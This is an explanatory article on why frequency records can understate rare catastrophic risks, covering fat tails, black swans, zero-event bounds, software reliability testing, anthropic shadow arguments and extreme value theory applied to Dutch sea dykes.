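# Fat tails, black swans and the limits of frequency data for unprecedented catastrophes

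## What are fat tails, black swans and the turkey problem?

Most estimates of risk start from a count, such as accidents per flight, wars per century or meltdowns per reactor-year. These counts, called frequency data, work well for harms that happen often and stay within a familiar size. Some writers, drawing on statistics and philosophy, argue that frequency data work badly for disasters that are rare, very large or entirely new, and that the resulting estimates tend to be too low. They have applied this argument to financial crashes, wars, epidemics, nuclear reactors and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Its standard ideas are fat tails, black swans and the turkey problem. These often appear together, sometimes as if they were a single idea, but each gives a different reason to distrust the record.

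The turkey problem descends from a story about a chicken in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). A man feeds the chicken every day of its life, then wrings its neck. Russell remarks that the bird needed a subtler idea of how far nature is uniform. He was writing about induction, the step from past cases to future ones. Repetition causes animals and people to expect more of the same, and he asked whether it also gives them a reasonable ground for that expectation. Habit alone can't show that people who expect the sun to rise tomorrow are any better placed than the chicken.

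In *The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb, 2008), Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes on probability, replaces the chicken with a turkey. The turkey is fed well for 1,000 days, and each day adds to the statistical evidence that humans care about its welfare. Its confidence is highest on the last evening, and on day 1,001 it is killed. The turkey problem is the mistake of growing more confident of safety with each quiet day when the process that produces the quiet will also end it. The essay came out in September 2008, as banks were failing, and was aimed at bankers. A friend of Taleb's had bought a package of subprime loans with borrowed money, reasoning that thirty years of history showed the trade to be safe.

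### Distributions and their tails

A probability distribution gives the values a quantity might take and how likely each is. For disasters, the most convenient way to read one is to pick a size x and find the chance that an event exceeds it, written P(X > x). The tail is the region of very large x, where the important property is how fast this chance shrinks as x grows.

In the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, the chance of a value far above the average shrinks extremely fast with distance. Statisticians measure the spread of a Gaussian in standard deviations, or sigmas, and about 68% of values lie within one sigma of the average. A value more than 4 sigmas above the average is about 720 times rarer than one more than 2 sigmas above it, and a value more than 8 sigmas above is about 51 billion times rarer still. Adult heights roughly follow this pattern, which is why nobody has ever met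 a person four metres tall.

Wealth behaves differently. As an illustration, Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, gives a population in which 1 person in 1,000 owns more than $4 million, 1 in 4,000 more than $8 million and 1 in 16,000 more than $16 million. He leaves the entry for $32 million blank. The answer is 1 in 64,000, because each doubling of the fortune divides the number of people by four, however rich they already are. A quantity with this property is fat-tailed, and its tail follows a power law:

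P(X > x) ∝ x^(−α)

The number α is the tail exponent. Doubling x divides the chance by 2^α, so if the chance falls to a quarter, α is 2. A lower α means a fatter tail. The formula has to hold only for large x, so the middle of the distribution can have almost any shape.

| Tail exponent α | Doubling the size divides the chance by | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | finite | finite |
| 2 | 4 | finite | infinite |
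| 1.5 | 2.8 | finite | infinite |
| 1 | 2 | infinite | infinite |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | infinite | infinite |

When α is 2 or below, the variance is infinite. The standard deviation, or "sigma", is its square root, so it can't be used to measure how extreme an event is. The infinite mean is a property of the mathematical curve, since no real war can kill more people than exist. In practice, the average calculated from the data never settles. It drifts for years and then jumps when a new record-breaking event arrives.

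Terms vary between authors. "Heavy-tailed" usually covers a wider class than "fat-tailed", including the lognormal distribution. The lognormal's tail eventually thins out faster than any power law, but it can look much like one over the range that data cover. Some papers report 1/α, written ξ, or the density's exponent, α + 1, instead of α, so readers need to convert the figures before comparing them.

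### Two tall people, one rich one

Suppose two people picked at random have a combined height of 4.1 metres. That is very unlikely, but if it happens, the most likely split is 2.05 metres each. If they instead have $36 million between them, Taleb puts the most likely split at about $35,999,000 and $1,000, rather than $18 million each.

If heights follow a Gaussian, the chance of exceeding 3 sigmas is 0.00135, so the chance of two independent 3-sigma events is about 1.8 in a million. The chance of a single 6-sigma event is about 1 in a billion, which makes the pair more than 1,800 times as likely. (Taleb says in a note that this is simplified, because the 6-sigma event should strictly be paired with an ordinary one, but the pattern holds after the correction.) The wealth table shows the reverse. The chance that two people both own more than $16 million is (1 in 16,000) squared, or 1 in 256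 million, while the chance that one person owns more than $32 million is 1 in 64,000. The single larger fortune is therefore 4,000 times as likely as the pair.

Taleb uses the name Mediocristan for quantities that behave like height and Extremistan for those that behave like wealth. The difference matters to anyone who insures against loss. Ruin in Mediocristan takes a long run of bad luck, which gives some warning, but in Extremistan it most likely comes from a single event. A chart in Taleb's 2008 essay tracks a portfolio of derivatives exposed to British interest rates from 1988 to 2008. Close to 99% of the variation over those twenty years came from a single day, when the European Monetary System broke down, so an analyst with the figures for every other day would have known almost nothing about the portfolio.

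Fat tails mean fewer upsets, not more. Fattening the tails of a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) while holding its variance fixed moves probability from the intermediate range into both the centre and the far extremes. By Taleb's figures, between 75% and 95% of outcomes in financial markets stay within one standard deviation, compared with 68% for a Gaussian. A fat-tailed process therefore looks calmer than a Gaussian one on most days, and a long calm is roughly what one should expect from it.

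Fat tails also make the mean hard to estimate from data. In a power law that produces the 80/20 pattern (a fifth of the people own four-fifths of the land), with α a little above 1.1, about 92% of observations fall below the true mean. The few above it account for most of the total, and a short record will probably lack the largest of them. Taleb calculates that estimating the mean in the 80/20 case takes at least a hundred billion observations to match the accuracy that 30 observations give for a Gaussian.

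### Black swans and grey ones

A black swan is an event for which the observer lacks the right distribution, which the discussion so far has assumed is known. The name comes from the old European belief that all swans were white, which held until Dutch sailors reached Western Australia in 1697. MacTutor, a history-of-mathematics archive, reproduces Taleb's best-known definition in *Prologue to The Black Swan*, an extract from his 2007 book. The definition has three parts. The event lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past points convincingly to its possibility; it has an extreme impact; and afterwards people make up explanations that make it look predictable. The third part describes human psychology more than the event, and Taleb later dropped it, describing black swans more plainly as consequential things that fall outside what a person can expect and model.

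Taleb insists that black swans depend on the observer. The slaughter is a black swan to the turkey but not to the butcher, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 surprised the victims but not the people who planned them. So nobody can draw up an objective list of black swans, or a probability model of them, since an event that someone has modelled is no longer a black swan to that person. An observer can be surprised without having reasoned badly. Someone who has seen only white swans has good reason to expect the next one to be white, but a zoologist who knows how much plumage varies within a species has more evidence and should be less sure.

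Taleb distinguishes black swans from fat-tail events, though readers often treat the two terms as synonyms. Black swans come from incomplete knowledge, he writes, and "it is just that fat tails make them worse", by increasing the damage a surprise can do. He calls a large, very infrequent event that is still consistent with a statistical model a grey swan. His example is the fall of the pound after the 2016 Brexit referendum. The drop was a black swan to a currency analyst with a Gaussian model, but on a chart that assumes a power law, it sits close to the line traced by earlier movements.

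When the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998, at least two of its partners, according to Taleb, excused themselves by calling the loss a ten-sigma event. Under a Gaussian, a move of that size has a chance of about 1 in 10^23. Under a power law with the same scale and α = 2, the chance is 1 in 203. If those are the only two candidates, someone who was 99.9% sure of the Gaussian before the loss should afterward give it a probability of about 2 in a billion billion. The loss seemed so improbable because the partners had the wrong distribution.

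### Three claims in one

"The past understates the risk" can therefore mean at least three things, and the evidence for each is different.

One is that *extremes dominate*. A handful of events can account for nearly all the harm even when the process is well understood. An insurer who knew that losses followed a power law with an α of 1.2 would understand why enormous losses occur, but would still find the business very difficult to run.

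Another is that *the event lies outside the observer's model*. Long-Term Capital Management is an example, as is a fault tree that omits the part that later breaks. This can happen without fat tails, since the model may omit just one failure that always causes the same loss.

The last is that *the process changes*. The record was accurate and the model fitted it, but the conditions that produced the record no longer hold.

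The turkey problem is separate from the problem of extreme values that dominate the data. The turkey gets about the same ration every day for a thousand days, so its data show no sign of a fat tail. Fitting a power law to the rations would not have helped, because such a model can only predict unusually large rations, and death is not a large value of the quantity being measured. The slaughter was outside the turkey's model because the turkey lacked a fact about farmers. It was also a change of process, since the daily feeding ended, although a farmer might say that fattening and slaughter are stages of one plan. The turkey's case is worse than ordinary bad luck because the feeding was part of the cause of the killing, so every reassuring day also brought the slaughter nearer.

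Distinguishing these claims is useful because a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. Where extremes dominate, a statistician can fit the tail and extrapolate beyond the largest event so far. Where the model has a gap, the remedy is knowledge of mechanisms, from near misses or from somebody in the butcher's position. Where the process changes, old frequencies may have no bearing on the new conditions, however well anyone fits them. Evidence for one claim also does not necessarily support the others. For example, showing that war deaths follow a power law does not show that some unprecedented danger is likely.

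In the 2008 essay, Taleb deliberately treats unknown tails as fat. He puts cases where he knows little about the probabilities into Extremistan "for the sake of decision making", and he says that using a power law does not commit him to the view that the real process follows one. This is defensible as a rule of prudence, but it would be a mistake to read the label as a measurement, since only a fat tail, not an unknown one, implies that large disasters are more likely than they look.

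The claims are connected, though. A fat-tailed process is quiet most of the time, so its data usually look Gaussian and observers settle on a Gaussian model. An event that could have been a grey swan then becomes a black one. The mistake is hard to catch because, as Taleb points out, one 20-sigma event is enough to rule out thin tails, but no run of quiet days can rule out fat ones unless the observer has some other way of understanding the process.

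### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the case against relying on past frequencies looks like this.

1. A rare disaster is missing from most records of the process that can produce it, so a quiet record is weak evidence of safety. (On its own this supports ignorance and not alarm, since safe processes produce quiet records too.)
2. For some kinds of harm, the sizes of events are fat-tailed. The average of past losses then usually lies below the expected loss, because the record is too short to contain the events that would raise it.
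3. Calculations of risk leave out some of the ways in which disasters happen, and the omissions make the calculated risk too low more often than too high.
4. Some dangers appear only after conditions change, and sometimes the same conditions that keep the record quiet bring the disaster closer. Frequencies from before the change then give no guide to what comes after it.
5. Other evidence, such as near misses, knowledge of mechanisms and the judgement of forecasters, is not good enough to correct the error.
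6. Therefore, for any hazard to which premise 2, 3 or 4 applies, past frequencies understate the risk.
7. Where the possible loss is enormous or irreversible, people should accordingly take more precaution than the frequencies alone would justify.

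## What can a record without disasters tell us?

The first premise of that argument is that a record without disasters is weak evidence of safety. How weak depends on the length of the record and on when the danger, if it exists, should have become apparent. Statisticians have two standard answers for the simplest case, a process that has run n times without failing.

### The rule of three and Laplace's rule

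Suppose each trial has the same chance p of disaster, and no trial affects another. The chance of getting through all n trials safely is then (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. The upper bound on p is usually set where this chance is 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 1,000 days without a disaster, the upper bound is about 0.3% a day, since any higher risk would have caused a disaster by now at least 95% of the time.

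Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications. A surgeon who has operated 60 times without a death can rule out only death rates above about 5%.

The other answer is a best estimate instead of an upper bound. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace began from ignorance, treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each value then gets a weight of (1 − p)^n, according to how well it explains the quiet record. The weighted average, with both integrals running from 0 to 1, is

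∫ p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. After 1,000 quiet days, it gives a 1 in 1,002 chance of disaster the next day, or about 0.1%. After n quiet trials, the chance that the next m will all be quiet is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). So a turkey that followed Laplace would have been very confident of surviving day 1,001, but would have given itself only about even odds of surviving another thousand days.

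A prior is the spread of belief that someone holds before seeing the data. Statisticians have proposed several priors to represent ignorance, including Laplace's flat prior. Harold Jeffreys's prior gives 1 in 2,002 for the same thousand days, and J. B. S. Haldane's in effect gives zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns about such conflicts and recommends building priors from whatever people know about the hazard.

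Choosing the upper bound to be careful makes an estimate pessimistic, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that this pessimism compounds when people combine several bounds. Suppose none of ten different disasters has happened in 1,000 days. Adding ten bounds of 0.3% gives a 3% daily risk of some disaster. But those same days were free of all ten, so applying the rule once, to "any of the ten", gives 0.3%.

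Both formulas also depend on conditions that real hazards often violate. The chance of disaster has to stay constant, which it did not for the turkey. The trials have to be independent. If a thousand houses share a floodplain and the river stays low for a year, an insurer can count 1,000 house-years without a flood and get a bound of 0.3% a year, despite having watched only one river for one year. Past exposure also has to resemble future exposure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that the reliability of a computer operating system differs greatly from one site to another, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure measured in one environment into one for another.

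### When quiet counts as evidence

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, covers the turkey as well as the steady hazard. Take one hypothesis on which the process is dangerous and another on which it is safe. Then:

odds of danger after the quiet = odds of danger before × P(quiet | dangerous) ÷ P(quiet | safe)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a quiet record under the dangerous hypothesis divided by its probability under the safe one. If trouble was likely by now under the dangerous hypothesis, the ratio is far below 1 and the quiet record greatly lowers the odds of danger. If quiet was equally likely under both hypotheses, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however long the record is. The table shows the effect of 1,000 quiet days, starting from a 50% belief in danger and taking the safe hypothesis to mean zero risk.

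| Dangerous hypothesis | Chance of 1,000 quiet days | Belief in danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1% risk every day | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 0.3% risk every day | 5% | 5% |
| 0.1% risk every day | 37% | 27% |
| 0.01% risk every day | 90% | 48% |
| Slaughter on day 1,001 | 100% | 50% |

If a hazard's rate is constant, a thousand days without a disaster nearly rule out a daily risk of 1%, but are only weak evidence against a risk of 0.01%, which would probably have left the same record. The turkey can learn even less from its record, because a farmer would feed it for a thousand days whether he was fattening it or keeping it as a pet.

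In a less tidy version of the story, surviving longer gives the turkey reason both to trust the farmer more and to worry more about the next day. Suppose the turkey thinks it equally likely that it is a pet or that the farmer will kill it on some day between 901 and 1,100, with each of those days as likely as any other. On the evening of day 900, its chance of dying the next day is 0.25%. If it is still alive on the evening of day 1,000, half the dangerous days have passed, and its belief that it is a pet should rise from 50% to 67%. But its chance of dying the next day has also risen, to 0.33%, because the remaining danger is spread over fewer days.

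A ratio of 1 doesn't support alarm either. Calm is a bad sign only if there is reason to think the dangerous process is quieter than the safe one. Sometimes there is. A forest where rangers put out every small fire has fewer fires than one that burns regularly, but more fuel on the ground. Usually, though, a ratio near 1 leaves people with what they already knew about the mechanism. Therefore, anyone who cites the space shuttle's early flights or the first few years of generative AI as reassurance needs to say how likely that record would have been if the danger were real.

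### The cost of proving a very low rate

Even when the rate is constant, showing that it is very low can take impractically long. Engineers faced this problem when computers took over the controls of aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for civil airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. By the rule of three, demonstrating such a rate would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years.

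Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by Bayesian methods. If an observer starts with no knowledge of a program's reliability and sees it run for t₀ hours without failure, the chance that it will run for a further t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). The chance of another failure-free period of the same length is therefore only one half. An engineer who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must first observe the software run that long without failing.

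In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testing a single copy until it failed once would take about 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years, and a single failure would be poor evidence of the failure rate. They thought budgets would rarely cover more than ten copies.

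The test would still take too long if faults were fixed as they were found. The faults that cause the most trouble tend to appear early, and after each fix the next fault takes longer to appear. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the debugging records of six programs and estimated that the last bug that had to be fixed to meet the standard would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

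Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote, so that two would have to fail together to cause an accident. If the failures are independent, multiplying modest failure rates produces a tiny one. For example, if each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independence implies about three joint failures in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli ask what would happen if the true rate of joint failure were one in ten million hours, more than 300 times higher. A hundred-year test would still probably show no joint failures. The chance of that result is about 92% at the higher rate and nearly 100% if failures are independent, so it would shift the odds between the two hypotheses by less than a tenth. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program, run on a million inputs, failed together far more often than independence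 would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle.

Confidence that disasters are very rare has to come mostly from something other than a record without them. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an engineer tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants even odds that it will run for a million hours without failing. The engineer essentially has to believe in those odds before testing begins. A good development method might justify that belief, but its own track record is usually short. By Laplace's rule, a method that has succeeded ten times out of ten has a 1 in 12 chance of failing next time.

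None of this shows that the software is unsafe. Some complex products do reach extraordinary reliability, and their makers learn this from having many copies in use over a long time. Telephone switches in the United States reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. Engineers can't know in advance that software will be this reliable, so one response is to assume less reliability. British nuclear guidelines of the time didn't let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, a rate that about 30,000 trials without a failure can support.

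Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Butler and Finelli themselves calculate that if a system takes one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they could reach the one-in-a-billion standard in about 16 months. A flight-control computer takes ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed would save no time. Most catastrophes can't be tested faster than real time either, since there is no way to run through a thousand years of geopolitics in a short period.

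### The anthropic shadow

If an asteroid had wiped out our ancestors, nobody would be here to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people therefore systematically underestimate how often catastrophes that leave no observers occur. The anthropic shadow is the set of histories that no observer could find in their past.

In one example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Each period therefore has a 5% chance of an eruption that humans survive and a 50% chance of no eruption. Survivors looking back will find eruptions in about 5 of every 55 periods, or 1 in 11, although the true rate is 5.5 times as high.

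Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but denies that survivors should multiply their count by 5.5. The calculation starts from a known rate and works out what survivors would see, whereas real survivors know what they see and want to find the rate. Write P for the chance of an eruption and Q for the chance of surviving one. The probability of k eruptions in n periods, all survived, is proportional to

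P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k

The last factor doesn't depend on P, so it cancels in any comparison of eruption rates. The rest is the formula for a biased coin, and the best estimate of P is the observed frequency, k/n. If the record shows one eruption in 11 periods, a rate of 1 in 11 makes that record about 72 times more likely than a rate of 1 in 2 does.

Thomas considers the mistake a form of base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how probable something was before the latest evidence. Survivors see fewer eruptions than the underlying rate would suggest, but their long survival is already evidence that eruptions are rare, and the two effects cancel. He imagines a Martian, Jill, whose existence doesn't depend on anything that happens on Earth. Jill estimates the eruption rate from Earth's geological record in the normal way. Thomas sees no reason why Jack, an Earthling with the same record,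 should reach a different number.

The case for the anthropic shadow is most persuasive when anyone able to ask the question must have survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom argued in 2005 that if intelligent observers take at least 4.6 billion years to arise, the Earth's long survival can't rule out even a typical rate of one sterilising event every thousand years, because all observers would find a long safe past behind them, however lucky they had been. This is like survivorship bias, where a researcher who seeks out centenarians to study their diet learns little from the fact that none of them died young. But Thomas points out that if the researcher had picked ten people at random in their youth and all ten had reached 100, the researcher would learn a good deal about the diet from their survival.

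The central question is whether people should treat their own existence as part of the evidence or as background, fixed before they weigh any evidence. Thomas treats it as part of the evidence. He says that scientists had to discover how long observers needed to evolve, and that the long time they found is evidence of a low rate. He expects other philosophers to dispute the way he connects chances with beliefs about one's own place in the world. *against anthropic shadow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also concludes that simple counting is "probably ok after all", although its author allows a high chance of having missed something.

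Thomas's algebra seems right within the volcano model, and it removes the general reason for inflating historical frequencies. But a short record still provides limited evidence. For an event that would certainly kill everyone, the count is always zero, so the record can only give the same upper bounds on frequency as any other record with no events.

### A bound on natural extinction

Our species has survived for at least 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this record to limit the combined extinction risk from all natural causes, including asteroids, supervolcanoes and causes nobody has thought of. If the yearly extinction rate is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of about 1 in 14,000 a year, humans would have had only a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years,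 so the paper treats higher rates as almost excluded. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance is one in ten, so higher rates are unlikely but not nearly excluded. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the second bound to 1 in 870,000 a year.

These figures measure how well each rate explains the record, not the probability that the rate is high, so someone with strong prior reasons to expect frequent extinctions could still favor a higher rate.

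Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested whether the anthropic shadow could spoil the result. They modelled the time humans needed to become observers, meaning creatures able to examine their own past. The bounds moved by less than a factor of two when that step happened by chance at a constant rate, even if it was typically very slow. This is because, if extinction were frequent, the lucky few who became observers would mostly have done so early and would look back on a short past. The bound collapsed only when observers needed a nearly fixed time of almost 200,000 years to emerge. They judge this implausible, since biological and cultural change always involves some chance. By Thomas's reasoning, the correction was unnecessary because the full evidence leads back to the original bound under all of these models. The two approaches therefore give similar bounds except in that extreme case,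 though they disagree about the principle.

The bound covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen since those early humans lived. That includes asteroids, which our ancestors also faced, but not nuclear war or engineered diseases, since we can't learn how dangerous nuclear weapons are from 200,000 years without them. Some hazards fall in between, such as a natural disease that aircraft spread around the world.

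The relevant record for nuclear weapons begins in 1945. By the rule of three, 81 years without human extinction give an upper bound of about 3.7% a year, compared with 1 in 67,000 a year for natural causes, based on 200,000 years. Even the 3.7% bound assumes a constant rate, but according to *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of possible causes, new technology will probably make even more devastating weapons possible.

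## How does extreme value theory estimate events larger than any on record?

A record with no disasters in it gives only an upper bound on how often they happen. But many records contain smaller events of the same kind, such as ordinary storm surges on a coast where a catastrophic one is possible. The sizes of these events show how quickly events become rarer as their size increases. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that models the largest values in a sample, extends that pattern to events larger than any on record.

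Taleb illustrates the need for such estimates with an engineer who designs a levee from past floods. If she takes the recorded frequencies literally, she assigns zero probability to any flood above the record, even though the record flood itself broke an earlier record. Taleb names this mistake after the Roman poet Lucretius, who wrote that a man believes the biggest river he has seen is the biggest there is.

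Suppose each year's highest water level is independent of the others and comes from the same distribution. After n years, next year is as likely as any earlier year to have the highest level, so the chance of a new record is 1/(n + 1). After a century this is about 1%, whatever the shape of the tail. The tail determines how far a new record will exceed the old one. For a power law with α = 3, an event that breaks the record is on average 1.5 times as large as the old record. With α = 1.2, it is on average six times as large.

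### The two theorems

The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem is about the largest value in each block of data, such as the highest water level of each year. If F(x) is the chance that one observation is at most x, the chance that all n independent observations in a block are at most x is F(x)^n. The maximum M_n tends to grow with n, so statisticians subtract a constant b_n and divide by another, a_n, to keep it on a fixed scale. According to the theorem, if the rescaled maximum settles into any stable distribution as n grows, that distribution must have the form

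G(x) = exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ))

apart from a change of location and scale. The shape parameter ξ sorts the possible limits into three families.

| Shape | Family | Tail of the original data | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ξ > 0 | Fréchet | power law with α = 1/ξ | Pareto |
| ξ = 0 (limit exp(−e^(−x))) | Gumbel | thinner than any power law | Gaussian, lognormal |
| ξ < 0 | Weibull | stops at a finite maximum | uniform |

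For a power law with P(X > x) = x^(−α) for x above 1, the chance that all n values are at most x is (1 − x^(−α))^n. For large n, this is very close to exp(−n·x^(−α)), which is a Fréchet distribution with the same α. The typical maximum grows in proportion to n^(1/α), so with α = 2, going from 100 observations to 10,000 makes it ten times as large. The same increase in sample size raises the expected maximum of a Gaussian sample only from about 2.5 to 3.9 sigmas. Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett warned that Gaussian maxima approach their limit "with extreme slowness", and Taleb prefers the exact formula F(x)^n for Gaussian maxima.

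The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem covers every observation above a high threshold u, not just the largest in each block. It applies to the same broad class of distributions. As u rises, the excesses over it come to follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ is the same shape parameter as before. When ξ is 0, the right-hand side becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential tail.

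Analysts can estimate the chance of a huge flood from the frequency of exceedances and two fitted numbers, without knowing the whole distribution of water levels, provided the threshold is high enough for the approximation to hold. Using a threshold also wastes less data than using yearly maxima, which leave out the second-worst flood of a stormy year even if it was higher than the worst flood of a calm one.

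### From a record to a return level

The analyst first chooses a threshold high enough to exclude ordinary events that don't follow the tail formula and would distort the fit, but low enough to leave sufficient data. Analysts often repeat the fit at many thresholds and look for a range over which the estimated shape of the tail stays roughly constant.

The next step is to fit the shape. For a power law, the usual tool is the Hill estimator. If k observations x₁ to x_k lie above the threshold u, then

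α̂ = k ÷ [ln(x₁/u) + … + ln(x_k/u)]

This works because, above u, the logarithm of X/u has a mean of 1/α. Suppose five losses are 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3 and 8 times the threshold. Their logarithms add up to 4.46, so α̂ is 5/4.46, or 1.12. If the largest had been 4 instead of 8, the estimate would have been 1.33. The standard error is roughly α/√k, so even with 100 observations, an estimate of 1.2 has a standard error of about 0.12.

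A mean-excess plot helps to check the fit. It shows the average excess over u for each threshold u. If the tail is generalized Pareto with ξ below 1, the points lie near a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ), which for a power law equals 1/(α − 1). The line rises for a power law, stays flat for an exponential tail and falls for a bounded one. Taleb ran a version of this test on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and found that the average size of moves beyond a given level grew in proportion to the level, as expected under a power law.

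A maximum-to-sum plot tests whether a moment, such as the mean or the variance, is finite. The analyst raises each observation to a power p and divides the largest result by the sum. If the pth moment, the average of X^p, is finite, this ratio shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. With p = 4, the largest single day accounted for 79% of the sum in 56 years of S&P 500 data and 94% in 46 years of silver data. Taleb puts the expected share for Gaussian data at about 0.8%. A ratio that stays this high suggests that the fourth moment is infinite, which means the tail exponent α is 4 or less.

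The final product is usually a return level, the height that the yearly maximum exceeds with a chance of 1/T in any one year. If the threshold is exceeded λ times a year on average, the T-year return level is approximately

x_T = u + (σ/ξ) × [(λT)^ξ − 1]

or u + σ·ln(λT) when ξ is 0. As an invented example, take a tide gauge where the water passes 2 metres once a year on average, with σ equal to 0.3 metres.

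| Shape ξ | 100-year level | 10,000-year level |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 (bounded tail) | 3.1 m | 3.8 m |
| 0 (exponential tail) | 3.4 m | 4.8 m |
| 0.1 (power law, α = 10) | 3.8 m | 6.5 m |

With 100 exceedances, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so a century of data would not be enough to distinguish these rows reliably. Their estimates differ by about 0.6 metres at the 100-year level but 2.7 metres at the 10,000-year level. According to *Accounting for Seasonality in Extreme Sea Level Estimation* (2022), nuclear regulators require accurate estimates of the 10,000-year level, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded each year.

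A return level is also a single number, and the next extreme event may be much larger or smaller. *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (Pacifici, Padoan and Mysiak, 2025) therefore forecasts a range. It applies the threshold method to losses from floods, storms and extreme temperatures in the European Union from 1980 to 2023. The largest 5% of losses made up 64% of the total, and the smallest 75% made up only 7%. If a loss as bad as the worst 1% happened again, the forecast gives a 95% probability that it would be between about €5 billion and €37 billion. The largest loss in the data was about €35 billion in a day, from the German floods of July 2021.

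### Dutch sea dykes

The best-known success of these methods followed a North Sea storm surge in the winter of 1953, which broke through the Dutch dykes and, according to *Optimization of multiple storm surge risk mitigation strategies for an Island City* (2018), killed 1,836 people. The government formed the Delta Committee, which turned to the mathematician David van Dantzig. The Committee plotted storm-flood levels at the Hook of Holland, near Rotterdam, from 1859 to 1958. Its design levels for the coast had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded each year, or about 1% a century. At the Hook, the design level was 5 metres above the Dutch reference level, compared with 3.85 metres for the 1953 flood.

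The Committee was therefore using a century of data to estimate a 10,000-year flood. Three things made this reasonable. Storms push the North Sea against the coast every winter, so there were many smaller surges to learn from. The large surges came from the same mechanism as the small ones. And the tail was close to exponential, so making a flood ten times rarer added a roughly fixed height. In the invented example above, that height is about 0.7 metres, so an engineer who got the probability wrong by a factor of ten would build the dyke about 0.7 metres too low or too high. Under a power law with α = 1.2, by contrast, an event ten times rarer is nearly seven times as large.

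Dutch statisticians kept working on the estimate. Dienst Getijdewateren's *De Basispeilen langs de Nederlandse kust*, a government report on the design levels, notes that the Committee had recommended further work because the levels were uncertain. Laurens de Haan, one of the mathematicians behind the second theorem, described the research that followed in *Fighting the arch–enemy with mathematics* (de Haan, 1990). *Using 18th century storm-surge data from the Dutch Coast* lengthened the record by reconstructing three great storms from paintings, drawings, written accounts and shell deposits.

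Nobody can wait long enough to verify the 1 in 10,000 figure, just as nobody can test flight-control software for billions of hours. Confidence in the dykes therefore depends on the physics of surges as well as the fitted curve.

### The hidden tail

The hidden tail is the part of the mean that comes from events larger than any observed. We can calculate its expected share of the mean for a Pareto distribution, where P(X > x) = (L/x)^α above a minimum size L. If α is above 1, the mean is finite and equals αL/(α − 1).

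1. The events above some size K contribute ∫ x · αL^α x^(−α−1) dx to the mean, with the integral running from K to infinity. This equals αL^α K^(1−α)/(α − 1).
2. Dividing by the whole mean gives the share above K, which is (L/K)^(α−1).
3. Let S be the chance that a new event exceeds K. Since S = (L/K)^α, the share is S^(1 − 1/α).
4. Now let K be the largest of n observations. K varies from sample to sample, and so does S. For large n, S follows an exponential distribution with a mean of about 1/n, whatever the value of α.
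5. Averaging S^(1 − 1/α) over that exponential distribution gives

expected hidden share ≈ Γ(2 − 1/α) · n^(−(1 − 1/α))

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Here it is always between 0.88 and 1, so the second factor almost entirely determines the result.

| Tail exponent α | Hidden share, n = 100 | Hidden share, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 43% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 19% | 4% |
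| 2 | 9% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 4% | 0.2% |

Taleb gives a probability distribution for the hidden part of the mean, and the average of that distribution matches this formula. (The next equation in his chapter is presented as the mean above K but is actually the mean below it.) After 100 observations, the chance of exceeding the record is about 1 in 100 for every α in the table. Records of two hazards can therefore cover the frequencies of events equally well, yet leave out 4% of the average harm for one hazard and 43% for the other.

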